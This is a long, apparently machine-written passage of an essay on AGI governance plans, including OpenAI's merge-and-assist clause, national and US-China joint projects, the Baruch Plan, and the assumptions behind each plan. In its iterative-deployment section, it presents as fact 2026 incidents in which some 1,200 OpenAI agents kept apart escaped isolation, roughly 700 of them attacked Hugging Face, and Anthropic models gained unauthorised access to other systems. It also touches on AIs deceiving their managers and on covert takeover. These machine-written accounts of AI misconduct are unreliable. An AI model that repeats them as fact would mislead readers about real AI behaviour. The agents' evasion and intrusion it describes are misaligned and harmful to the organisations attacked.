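When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March 2019, it tried to protect the charter from investors. Investors and employees had to sign an agreement that the charter came first, even if this meant losing some or all of their financial stake. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and board members with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. In *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors received nothing.

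The commitment was still fairly easy to keep. OpenAI had about 100 employees and said it was focusing only on research, not commercial products. That July, it accepted $1 billion from Microsoft (Kahn, 2019).

A 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, describes the negotiations. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with preserving the clause at the top, and Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. He said that Altman denied the provision existed, even after Amodei read it aloud, until another colleague confirmed it. Altman doesn't remember this.

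Tech Brew's summary of the investigation gives the same outline. The account of the conversation relies heavily on Amodei, who now runs a competitor, but the provision matters more than what was said about it. OpenAI could still have stopped competing or offered help without merging. However, it had told the public that investors came second to the charter while giving its largest investor a veto over a merger, the strongest form of assistance.

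Dario Amodei, who had fought hardest for the clause, left OpenAI in 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. The next year they founded Anthropic, which became one of the projects most likely to trigger the clause.

In November 2023, while trying to remove Altman, OpenAI's board reportedly approached Anthropic about a merger. That would have been the closest OpenAI came to carrying out the promise, but the board was acting because it no longer trusted Altman, not because Anthropic was about to build AGI, as the charter had envisioned. Even if Microsoft had allowed the merger, it could have been worth much less to Anthropic because staff were threatening to leave with Altman, and the board couldn't make OpenAI's researchers help another project.

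### The restructuring and the 2026 principles

The clause survived OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company in October 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained before allowing the conversion. The clause would have disappeared by default under OpenAI's first proposal, according to an earlier comparison by the campaign.

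It is less clear how firmly the promise now binds OpenAI. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, which summarises a podcast interview with one of the campaign's lawyers, describes it as binding. But the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) says only that the new company "will publish" the charter, which it describes as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. An attorney general could argue that OpenAI breaks the agreement if it ignores those principles. A breach would be difficult to prove, since the charter's clause lets OpenAI decide when the promise applies and on what terms it would assist.

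Other parts of the agreement may help more. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If they treated stepping aside as a safety question, they wouldn't have to show that it was good for investors. The nonprofit that controls the company would have to approve a sale of major assets and give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. These rules make it easier for directors to keep the promise but don't require them to.

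On April 26, 2026, Altman published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None contains a promise to step aside. Altman did write that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding. That could mean several projects pausing to work together, whereas under the charter OpenAI would give up its own attempt so that another project could finish.

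index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* describes the change as a complete reversal on competition. That goes a little too far, because the new principles still allow for cooperation and the old charter remains in force on paper. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) notes a broader shift from the long-term risks of AGI to the social and economic effects of AI today. Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI changes its principles, but he didn't explain why this one was missing.

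Another provision tied to AGI seems to have ended the next day. Microsoft was supposed to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, but Willison (2026) wrote on April 27 that this arrangement appeared to be over.

In September 2026, the Not For Private Gain campaign found that the charter was still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact. OpenAI had given little public indication of how it regarded the obligation and had no public procedure for meeting it. The campaign asked OpenAI to confirm the commitment in its first annual report on its mission and to describe any preparations it had made to carry it out.

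### Has a rival already met the conditions?

Some critics think OpenAI should already have stopped competing. A post summarised in daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* argues this on the grounds that Altman's forecasts had come to put AGI about two years away and that OpenAI's main models ranked behind those of Anthropic and Google. The *New Yorker* writers suggested that the moment to do so had arguably come in June 2025, when Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started".

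The case for the first observation has become stronger. Not For Private Gain cites an interview in which Altman said he expected that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. If he was right, a company weeks or months behind would very probably have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. Anthropic also led the public rankings in November and had delayed its next model to work on safety, so OpenAI would have trouble denying that Anthropic was safety-conscious.

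The argument is weaker on whether Anthropic came close "before we do", because the forecast that puts Anthropic near AGI puts OpenAI even nearer. Public rankings don't settle this either, because they leave out both companies' unreleased models. OpenAI could reasonably claim that the condition hasn't been met, but it would have to explain how it reads "before we do" and what it knows about its rivals, which it has had eight years to do.

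OpenAI would also give up far more by stepping aside now than it would have in 2019. The nonprofit's share of the company alone is worth close to $200 billion, and OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Hundreds of millions of people were using its products by early 2024. OpenAI could perhaps stop training more powerful models and keep running the existing ones, but investors put in their money expecting much more than that.

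### The case for wide access

OpenAI has given reasons for preferring a different route to safety. In *Our principles*, Altman writes that either a few companies will control superintelligence or people will hold its power in a decentralised way, and that the second outcome is much better. His goal is to put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. Brockman made a similar argument in 2016. This view gives OpenAI a reason not to help any single project win.

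Altman combines this with iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually more capable systems and learning from how people use them. He argues that society has to understand and adapt to each level of ability before the next arrives, and that this can't happen if the technology stays in a laboratory. In 2019, OpenAI was nervous about releasing its language model GPT-2. Altman now thinks that worry was misplaced but says it led OpenAI to this strategy. He also says iterative deployment can't be the only safety measure and that OpenAI still needs technical work on alignment.

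In March 2019, OpenAI co-founders Brockman and Sutskever had emphasised a different danger. They wrote in *The OpenAI Mission* that powerful systems are hard to change once people are using them, as the long struggle to add security to the internet had shown. They therefore wanted to address the risks of AGI before anyone created it.

Which approach is better depends partly on how suddenly AI improves. If it improves gradually, as Christiano expected, early releases can reveal problems while they are still small. If AI instead makes a decisive jump inside a laboratory, experience with weaker products may not prepare anyone for it, and a promise to give the leading project more time would be more valuable.

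Events in 2026 exposed a gap in iterative deployment by showing that a model can cause harm before the public has had a chance to learn from using it. During internal tests, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The models involved included one that OpenAI had not yet released, and the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. These incidents would make it harder for either company to accept the other as the careful project that deserved its help.

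## One joint project run by governments

OpenAI's promise depended on a company choosing to stop. A government can order companies to stop, or bring their researchers into one public project. The law then gives that project its lead. If its closest rivals are banned or have joined it, the project can spend ten years on alignment without cutting its precautions to stay ahead. But someone has to find and shut down secret projects, and keep whoever commands the public project from misusing it.

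### The AI Nanny and the CERN model

Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI himself, wanted a limited system to hold back superintelligence until people knew how to create it safely. He called it an "AI Nanny" in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. He made the academic case the next year in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*.

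The Nanny would exceed people in intelligence by about as much as people exceed apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a vast number of robots. Its makers would program it not to change its goals or quickly increase its own intelligence. It would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work, and would avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admitted was arbitrary.

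Goertzel thought that nobody could stop technology from advancing, that small groups would be able to do increasing damage with it, and that people would find it harder to keep watch. He also thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than a trustworthy superintelligence. When critics told him it would require a world government, he more or less agreed. He thought either somebody would install the Nanny without asking everyone else (a pivotal act), or the most powerful governments would cooperate far more closely than they did in 2011 (a joint public project). He considered both routes conceivable, and he expected cooperation to become easier once leaders saw the danger.

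According to LessWrong's entry on *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute objected that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel's partial answer was that the Nanny wouldn't have to keep its goals stable while rewriting itself. But it would still have to work out what most people would oppose and run much of the world for up to two centuries, which makes it far less limited than the task-directed AGI MIRI later wanted. Goertzel admitted that nobody could specify the Nanny's goals precisely, and that if it were told to consider that it was misinterpreting them, it might misinterpret that instruction too.

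Other early proposals took CERN as their model, as Hassabis later did. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an international AI laboratory in *The New York Times* in 2017, and a group of European researchers launched a similar campaign in 2018. Both mainly wanted to pool money and talent. CERN is a good model for sharing costs, but a poor one for ending a race because it has never needed the power to close other physics laboratories. Atomic energy is a closer precedent, because in 1946 the United States officially proposed giving an international body a monopoly on the dangerous work.

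### What the Baruch Plan offered

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the 1940s attempt to put nuclear technology under international control for lessons about AI. The attempt began with the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a group led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted for the US State Department in March 1946. The group assumed that inspections alone would not stop countries from building bombs. It wanted a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own every uranium mine and refinery and to carry out all work with military uses, including research. Countries could still run nuclear power plants under licence.

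The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would have an overwhelming advantage if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their soil. The United States would hand over its bombs, materials and factories in stages.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, to present the plan. Baruch left mining and refining to private companies. He demanded swift punishment for violators, possibly by atomic attack, with no country able to veto it. He also insisted that a survey of Soviet resources come first and that the United States keep its bombs until the end.

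Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, objected to that order. He said the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to go ahead.

The Soviet Union replied within days with a plan for all countries to destroy their atomic weapons within three months, punish violators under their own laws, and keep the veto. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time. In December, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to defeat it. The United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, and by 1959 the two sides had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

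### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors. Many American officials saw no need to give up a monopoly they expected to keep for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. By mid-1946, the Truman administration had given up on an agreement and was negotiating only for propaganda, and the Soviet government had similar motives.

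Better diplomats would still have faced two problems. Whichever side disclosed or disarmed first would have been worse off if the other then backed out. And monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States would have shown it where to bomb. The Soviets reasonably feared such bombing, since several American generals favoured a preventive attack. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities destroyed.

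The most encouraging lesson is that an extreme proposal can become official policy within months if a technology is frightening enough. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report went much further than the United Nations Charter, and its authors believed it could work. Some of its supporters cared mainly about American power. Zaidi and Dafoe think a plan of this kind may need such people, but they warn that this support can disappear quickly. Secretary of State James Byrnes, for example, came to support international control after finding that the bomb didn't help him negotiate with the Soviets, and his support rose and fell with how flexible he thought they were.

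Several differences make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies develop most of it, it already has great commercial value, and no city has been destroyed to show what it can do. The value of nuclear weapons also levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack. AI has no obvious point at which a country has enough, so a government that is ahead has more reason to keep going. Other conditions seemed more favourable to control. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about one another than they had in 1946 and had fewer directly opposed interests. They caution that we can't tell from one historical case how likely another attempt is to succeed.

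### National projects

When the idea of a government project returned in 2024, its best-known advocates wanted one country or alliance to run it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *The Project*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps through defence contracts. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

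Aschenbrenner offered this mainly as a forecast, but he also thought it was the only sane option. He doubted that a private company could keep China from stealing its models. He expected companies to race through the most dangerous period, whereas a single project could use part of its lead to work on safety. It could also use superintelligence to enforce a ban on dangerous projects elsewhere. He wasn't confident that a government would be competent at any of this. The time he forecast hasn't arrived yet, but in early December 2026 the leading American laboratories were still separate companies.

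In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on relations with China made the idea its leading recommendation. Its *Recommendations* called on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Early planners had wanted a single project so that it wouldn't have to race. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report based on a year of research into how to secure such a programme, warned that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If so, merging the laboratories would bring any spies into the project too, as Yudkowsky's rule about mergers implies.

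The research group Forethought examined the trade-offs most closely in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). According to the paper, a single project would stop Western companies from racing one another, but regulation could achieve some of the same effect. A single project would also remove the companies' reasons to check each other's systems and compete on safety.

The effect on China is harder to predict. Combining all the West's chips might give the United States a longer lead and therefore more time to pause. But China might respond by merging its own projects or by trying to slow the United States down, perhaps by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Even with a longer lead, a government that had justified the project by the need to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause for safety work.

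A single project could also be either more or less secure than several. It has fewer systems to defend and can draw on government help, but it gives attackers one very valuable target. Forethought concluded that merging projects would make theft more difficult but would also lead China to try harder to steal the technology. On this view, a single project would do more to keep AI from terrorists and small states than from China, the rival that worried Washington most.

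A rival might also destroy a project whose work it can't steal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each major power knows that others could sabotage its AI projects, for example by cyberattack, if it tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. The paper contrasts this with both a national bid for dominance and a private group's pivotal act. It says the standoff may soon exist and governments should keep it stable, but denies calling for attacks.

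If that is right, a national project keeps its lead only as long as its rivals choose not to sabotage it, and gathering everything in one place makes sabotage easier. But rivals need good intelligence to act in time. Zaidi and Dafoe think one reason the United States never attacked the Soviet bomb programme was that it didn't know how far the programme had got. Software would be easier to hide than a reactor, though the data centres that run it might not be.

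### International projects and Plan A

Bostrom had argued for collaboration partly because the main rivals are less of a threat to a project when they are part of it. In January 2026, Forethought published *The International AGI Project Series*, which assesses whether several governments should develop AGI together. One of its models is Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and other countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The series suggests treating AGI as shared commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon or a physics experiment. It also considers membership and voting rules that might make a US-led coalition workable.

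If such a coalition leaves out China, it is still one side in a race. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A, which begins with an agreement between the United States and China. The announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, describes how it would work. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them, nearly all in China, the United States or countries that depend on one of the two. The governments would then find existing chips through sales records and the heavy power use of large data centres, and move the chips to licensed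 data centres that each side could inspect.

Chips would therefore have the role that uranium had in 1946. The companies' dependence on huge numbers of specialised chips has weakened Shulman and Armstrong's argument that AI is harder to police than nuclear weapons. Plan A also addresses Wallace's complaint, since both countries open their data centres to inspection. China would have an extra reason to agree, because it is behind and the deal would enforce parity.

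The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, so a country with two million could still hide about 30,000. The group calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent would need more than ten years to produce a decisive advantage, which means the agreement has limited time to work. Its time is also limited because such agreements tend to break down, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. Better algorithms would also help anyone with hidden chips.

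Under Plan A, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and other companies would stay separate and continue to train models in the inspected data centres, but none could exceed a capability limit that both governments raised together. In the mid-2030s, the limit would stop rising at about the level of the most brilliant people. Vast numbers of AIs at that level would then work on alignment for several years while humans and other AIs watched them. An essay quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the aim as "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely". Nobody would need a lead, because the plan would require all of them to go slowly. MIRI wants a halt and would not let the companies continue even on those terms.

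Limiting the models would not be enough to keep the two countries equal. Suppose AI helped the American economy grow by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent. After ten years, the American economy would have grown about nine times as much (1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3), and China would have good reason to fear it. Plan A therefore confines the fastest growth to special zones that both countries monitor, which extends an agreement about chips to much of the world economy.

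A reader of the announcement doubted that the companies would stay private. The reader argued that a president would make a deal with China only if they believed superintelligence was dangerous enough to justify one, and that such a president would hardly leave it to businesses. The president could, the reader added, use emergency powers under the Defense Production Act to take the companies over. This may overstate the case, since governments have long let private companies build weapons under strict supervision. But a government takeover seems likely at some point in the kind of crisis the scenario imagines, and Plan A might then become two national projects bound by a treaty.

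Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good, even to people who probably wouldn't listen. So far, American and Chinese leaders have taken only small first steps in that direction.

### The American and Chinese talks of autumn 2026

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue under Trump and Xi in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. On September 25, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November.

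The name suggests more agreement than there was. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had started calling the technology "super intelligence". *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House said Xi had agreed to the new term. But the Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), has almost the same wording but uses "AI" throughout. The two countries have agreed to discuss AI in general, which doesn't show that they share a view of superintelligence.

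Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they talked about superintelligence with interest but didn't go into what it meant. An incident channel could be useful if, for example, an AI from one country attacked computers in the other and the first country's government needed to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. But neither government has announced inspections, a chip count or a limit on training, which Plan A would need first.

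The United States also tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. The restrictions help keep China behind, which gives China a reason to accept an enforced tie. They also show that the US government still hopes to win, much as American officials did in 1946. Plan A requires the United States to give up part of its advantage while it still has one, and nothing in the autumn talks suggests that it is ready to do so.

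### Who controls the project?

Even if governments agreed to everything, a legal monopoly on the most powerful AI would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government, even if no one planned a coup.

Forethought's earlier analysis explains why a single national project is particularly risky. If several companies have advanced AI, each has the expertise to notice when another's system behaves suspiciously, and each has to sell its best models to keep up. A single project can keep its best models for itself. Outsiders would be less likely to discover that somebody had secretly made the AI loyal to one person. The project would also work very closely with a government headed by a single president. Forethought's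 best guess was that these dangers made a single Western project a bad idea overall, though it was very uncertain and told readers not to be confident that such a project would be good.

Aschenbrenner thinks private control would be worse. He argues that the head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and that the laboratories' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He adds that no one would try to make nuclear weapons safer by giving them to several private companies. The American military could already seize power, he points out, but courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have long prevented it.

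This is a strong argument against leaving superintelligence to one executive, but it doesn't show that the old checks would work on an AGI project. The habits that have restrained governments for centuries depend on leaders needing the cooperation of many people, such as generals who can refuse an order. A president with an army of AI systems might need very few people's cooperation.

Better design could make such a project safer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a risk-monitoring team separate from the people managing the risks, and advance plans for responding to an attempted power grab inside the project. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and restricting the project's right to fund politicians or invest in the media. But it notes that a government can repeal such rules, while a company can't simply choose to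 have no real competitors. Forethought had seen no plan that explained what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had become powerful enough.

Dividing control among countries makes the checks stronger. The Acheson-Lilienthal group wanted to spread the Authority's plants across countries for this reason, and under Plan A, AIs from other countries and companies would watch each system. A president who wanted to seize power would have to deceive foreign inspectors as well as American ones. But China and the United States would each get a say over the other's AI, which both governments may find harder to accept than the risk of a coup. Power would also still be concentrated in two countries. Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who would follow the rules in return for access to the AIs and a share of the wealth.

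The planners' other reply is that the arrangement would be temporary. Goertzel's Nanny would have to give up control within 200 years, though only to a more intelligent AI. Under Plan A, once people were very sure that the AIs were aligned, perhaps around 2040, they would give the AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Human governments would still make policy, but an AI could refuse to launch a missile for a leader attempting a coup, which might well stop the coup. Giving AIs this power would also make everyone's safety depend permanently on whether the alignment work of the 2030s had succeeded.

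## Which assumptions the plans could not do without, and when each gave way

The government projects dropped some of the assumptions behind the private ones. Plan A needs no leader, and it relies on inspection instead of secrecy. But like every earlier plan, it assumes people can solve alignment in the time they have.

The table marks each assumption as a forecast, a condition or an aim, or as absent if a plan doesn't use it. MIRI's limited AGI, the pivotal act and Yudkowsky's adequate project share a row because they are parts of one plan.

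| Plan | Long lead | Secrecy and security | Cautious leaders | Time to solve alignment | A limited system is enough | Governments and rivals tolerate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI (from 2000) | Forecast | Condition | Aim | Aim | Absent | Absent |
| DeepMind's single team (from 2010) | Aim | Aim | Aim | Forecast | Absent | Condition |
| Bostrom's collaboration (2014) | Condition | Absent | Aim | Condition | Absent | Aim |
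| MIRI's limited AGI (2017) | Condition | Condition | Condition | Condition | Condition | Absent |
| OpenAI's promise (2018) | Aim | Absent | Condition | Aim | Absent | Condition |
| A national project (2024) | Aim | Aim | Forecast | Condition | Absent | Condition |
| Plan A (2026) | Absent | Absent | Aim | Aim | Condition | Condition |

Some of these entries are debatable. The Singularity Institute forecast that one project would pull far ahead, and aimed to make that project careful. Bostrom treats a long lead as necessary only to the extent that rivals distrust the leader. Hassabis expected clear enough signs before AGI for developers to know when to pause. Aschenbrenner expected courts, laws and generals to restrain the leaders of a national project.

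### Taking away one assumption at a time

MIRI's plan fails without a long lead, because a less careful rival could go ahead while the project was still aligning its AGI. The Friendly AI plan also fails, because a few days' lead might be enough to win but not to check the work. A national project with no lead over China would be in the same position. Plan A would be unaffected by the lack of a lead, Hassabis's pause could still work if every laboratory paused, and Bostrom's approach could work if rivals trusted the leader. OpenAI's promise would remove one competitor but gain little time if others were just as close.

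The plans that need a long lead also need secrecy, since a theft can suddenly end a lead. Bostrom's collaboration doesn't need secrecy, because he wanted the partners to share what they learned about controlling AI. Plan A needs nearly the opposite of secrecy, since it fails if somebody can hide a large enough project.

If a project's leaders are not cautious, a long lead helps little, because they may use it to make the system more powerful. Every plan that relies on a single project then fails. Plan A still works in a weaker form, because inspectors can hold a careless company to the limit, but only while both governments want to enforce it.

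None of these plans works if people can't solve alignment in the time available. A careful project could refuse to switch on its AGI, but it would then have no way to stop a less careful one. MIRI now wants a different plan, in which governments keep AI development halted for longer.

MIRI's plan and Plan A both fail if a limited AI system can't do the job they need it for. MIRI wanted the system to stop rival projects, while Plan A relies on AIs to help solve alignment, and a system might manage one but not the other. In a September 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo suggested that the pivotal act could be making progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that this would require an AI that could write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He thought such an AI would be more dangerous than one that designed molecular machinery.

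Neither the Friendly AI plan nor MIRI's states the last assumption, that no government would stop the project, but both depend on it. A government that learned what a laboratory was planning could close it before it acted. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, pointed out that a laboratory with enough power to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see this as a threat to their existence. The laboratory could do without their tolerance if it kept its plan secret until the end, but the plan would then depend even more on secrecy. Christiano thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over the world covertly.

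### Was the long lead the central assumption?

A careful project working alone must be ahead of its rivals by more time than its precautions take, as in Yudkowsky's dangerous year. If the precautions take twelve months and the project is fifteen months ahead, a leak that saves a rival six months leaves the project three months short. Secrecy therefore matters mostly because it protects the lead.

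Wei Dai made a similar comparison in 2019, when he described five "success stories" that AI safety researchers had in mind:

1. A sovereign AI takes over the world and runs it according to human values.
2. Operators use a limited AGI for one pivotal act.
3. Many AGIs each follow the short-term wishes of their own users, and compete successfully with any unaligned AGIs.
4. World powers agree to hold AI back, and in the meantime limited systems cure diseases and solve scientific problems.
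5. A project with a small lead uses AI research assistants to extend it.

Dai asked whether each story needed its AI to be more capable than its competitors, whether it assumed strong global coordination, and whether it would still work if safety measures made the AI less capable. The sovereign and pivotal act stories would still work because they assumed a large advantage, and the fourth story would because governments would be coordinating. The story of competing AGIs would not, because they had neither an advantage nor coordination to protect them. The research assistant story would still work with some loss of capability.

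By this comparison, either a lead or coordination could allow a project to be cautious. Rohin Shah, the alignment researcher whom Dai credited with the fourth story, thought strong coordination might not be needed if the helpful systems were safe without being less competitive. If so, a long lead wouldn't be needed either. The early planners wanted one because they expected safe designs to be slower to build or less capable.

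Dai's ratings also show that MIRI's move from a sovereign to a limited AGI made the technical problem easier but required more trust in the operators. He rated the safety problems behind the sovereign as very hard and those behind the pivotal act as only moderately hard, though he thought the pivotal act relied much more on the people in charge.

The long lead was therefore central to the plans in which one project acts alone, although governments could in principle make it unnecessary. There was no substitute for enough time to solve alignment, which even a long lead might not provide. In an online chat that MIRI published in November 2021, Yudkowsky said alignment would need a miracle to be possible at all, even if the first AGI developer had two years and kept its work from spreading.

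### When the lead disappeared

OpenAI's founding in December 2015 is the earliest date usually given for the end of the long lead. Yudkowsky's 2017 account supports this date, since he thought Hassabis had been building an adequate lead until Musk started an arms race. But DeepMind had already sold itself to Google because it couldn't compete alone for researchers. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky still expected DeepMind to build AGI first if it came soon, with somebody else following about a year later. OpenAI's founding gave DeepMind a serious rival, but not necessarily one that was close behind.

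The scaling of language models in 2019 and 2020 did more to undermine the original idea. Early planners had hoped that a small team could get ahead with an insight nobody else had. But OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had a similar design to GPT-2 and was more than a hundred times the size. A company could now make large gains by spending more on a widely known method. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that it had been "very unpleasantly surprising" how little complexity a system needed to generalise, and how quickly such systems improved with more computing power.

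The high cost of scaling is also evidence against this date. It kept most competitors out, and a rich company could still have outspent the few that remained. So scaling probably ended the chance of a long lead for a small team, but not for Google or another large company.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made it much less likely that one careful project could keep a lead. Google soon merged its two AI laboratories to move faster. But Google and OpenAI both already had large language models, so ChatGPT may have revealed how close they were more than it narrowed the gap. A small team's lead probably became unrealistic by 2020, and a large company's between 2020 and early 2023.

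Some planners took longer to accept this. In January 2025, Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, worried in *Ten people on the inside* that too much planning still assumed a responsible developer with a substantial lead. He thought people should spend more effort on worse cases.

### When people gave up on secrecy and caution

It is harder to say when the assumptions of secrecy and caution gave way, because they were mostly conditions that no project had met. In 2017, Yudkowsky already thought no project had adequate secrecy or leadership. But we can date when people stopped expecting such a project to appear.

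By 2021, Yudkowsky was saying that the field was losing its secrecy. He treated the time left before AGI as a shared resource that researchers used up whenever they published. Announcing a result used up some of it, a paper explaining the method used up more, and releasing the code or the model used up more still. Researchers did this because publications earned them status and higher salaries. He thought a company that waited until AGI was obviously near before closing its research would be too late, since almost everything a rival needed would already be public. Keeping ideas inside the company wouldn't be enough either, because if 150 employees knew them, some would chat about them over a beer.

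Yudkowsky wanted to run sizeable AI projects with trustworthy people and publish nothing, but said that nobody seemed able to do this yet. An anonymous participant thought it didn't sound impossible, since DeepMind and OpenAI already kept some work private and the group could probably find five trustworthy people with the right skills. Yudkowsky hoped DeepMind would let researchers form closed groups without hurting their careers. So in November 2021 he publicly described secrecy as missing, but had not yet given up on it.

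The release of ChatGPT in 2022 marks the loss of caution better than it marks the loss of the lead. Until then, companies had been fairly careful about releasing models, and afterwards they had strong commercial reasons to hurry. But the arrangements meant to protect caution had started failing earlier. DeepMind's first ethics board never met again after August 2015, and Microsoft gained its veto over OpenAI mergers in 2019. Some caution has survived, since Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026 that it would delay training its next model. But the companies lost much of their ability to be cautious alone, which the early plans required.

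In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released, Yudkowsky imagined researchers warning a laboratory's managers that its AI might be planning to deceive them. He expected the managers to carry on, partly because the warning would be uncertain and partly because competitors would be close behind.

### When time ran out

There is a clear record of MIRI recognising that solving alignment in time had become unrealistic, though nobody can say exactly when it became so. In December 2020, Soares admitted that MIRI's main research effort had largely failed. Eleven months later, the published chat showed a much wider audience that Yudkowsky thought the situation looked "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. He said that at the current rate of progress, people would not know enough about alignment when AGI arrived to keep anyone alive.

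In his "Death with Dignity" post of April 1, 2022, he wrote more bluntly that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment and should try to die with slightly more dignity. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply, summarizes the post's argument as three claims: that humanity is very likely doomed because nobody has a workable strategy, that people should still do whatever most improves the odds, and that thinking in terms of dignity will help them do it.

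Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so raising the chance from 1 to 2 percent earns almost the same dignity as raising it from one in a million to two in a million. He meant this to give people a reason to keep working when no single effort seemed likely to save anyone. He also warned them against betting everything on an unlikely scheme just because they would be doomed without it. He argued that people who did this went on to make one convenient assumption after another until they were planning for a world that didn't exist.

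The reply's author found the idea of dying with dignity demotivating, and some other readers thought it amounted to giving up. But at least one reader decided to start working on alignment because of the post.

The post came out on April Fools' Day and was presented as a joke at the end, so its date is awkward evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed a clarification that only the title and the last answer were a joke. The post also adds little about MIRI's expectations to what was already in the chat. The best dates are therefore December 2020 for MIRI's own recognition and November 2021 for its public statement, while April 2022 is when the pessimism became impossible to miss. These dates apply to MIRI, since Christiano, among others, never accepted that the problem was so nearly hopeless.

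MIRI changed its strategy later still. By April 2024, it was telling newsletter readers that it had become relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to stop frontier AI development "for a very long time" (MIRI 2024).

### Two assumptions without a clear end

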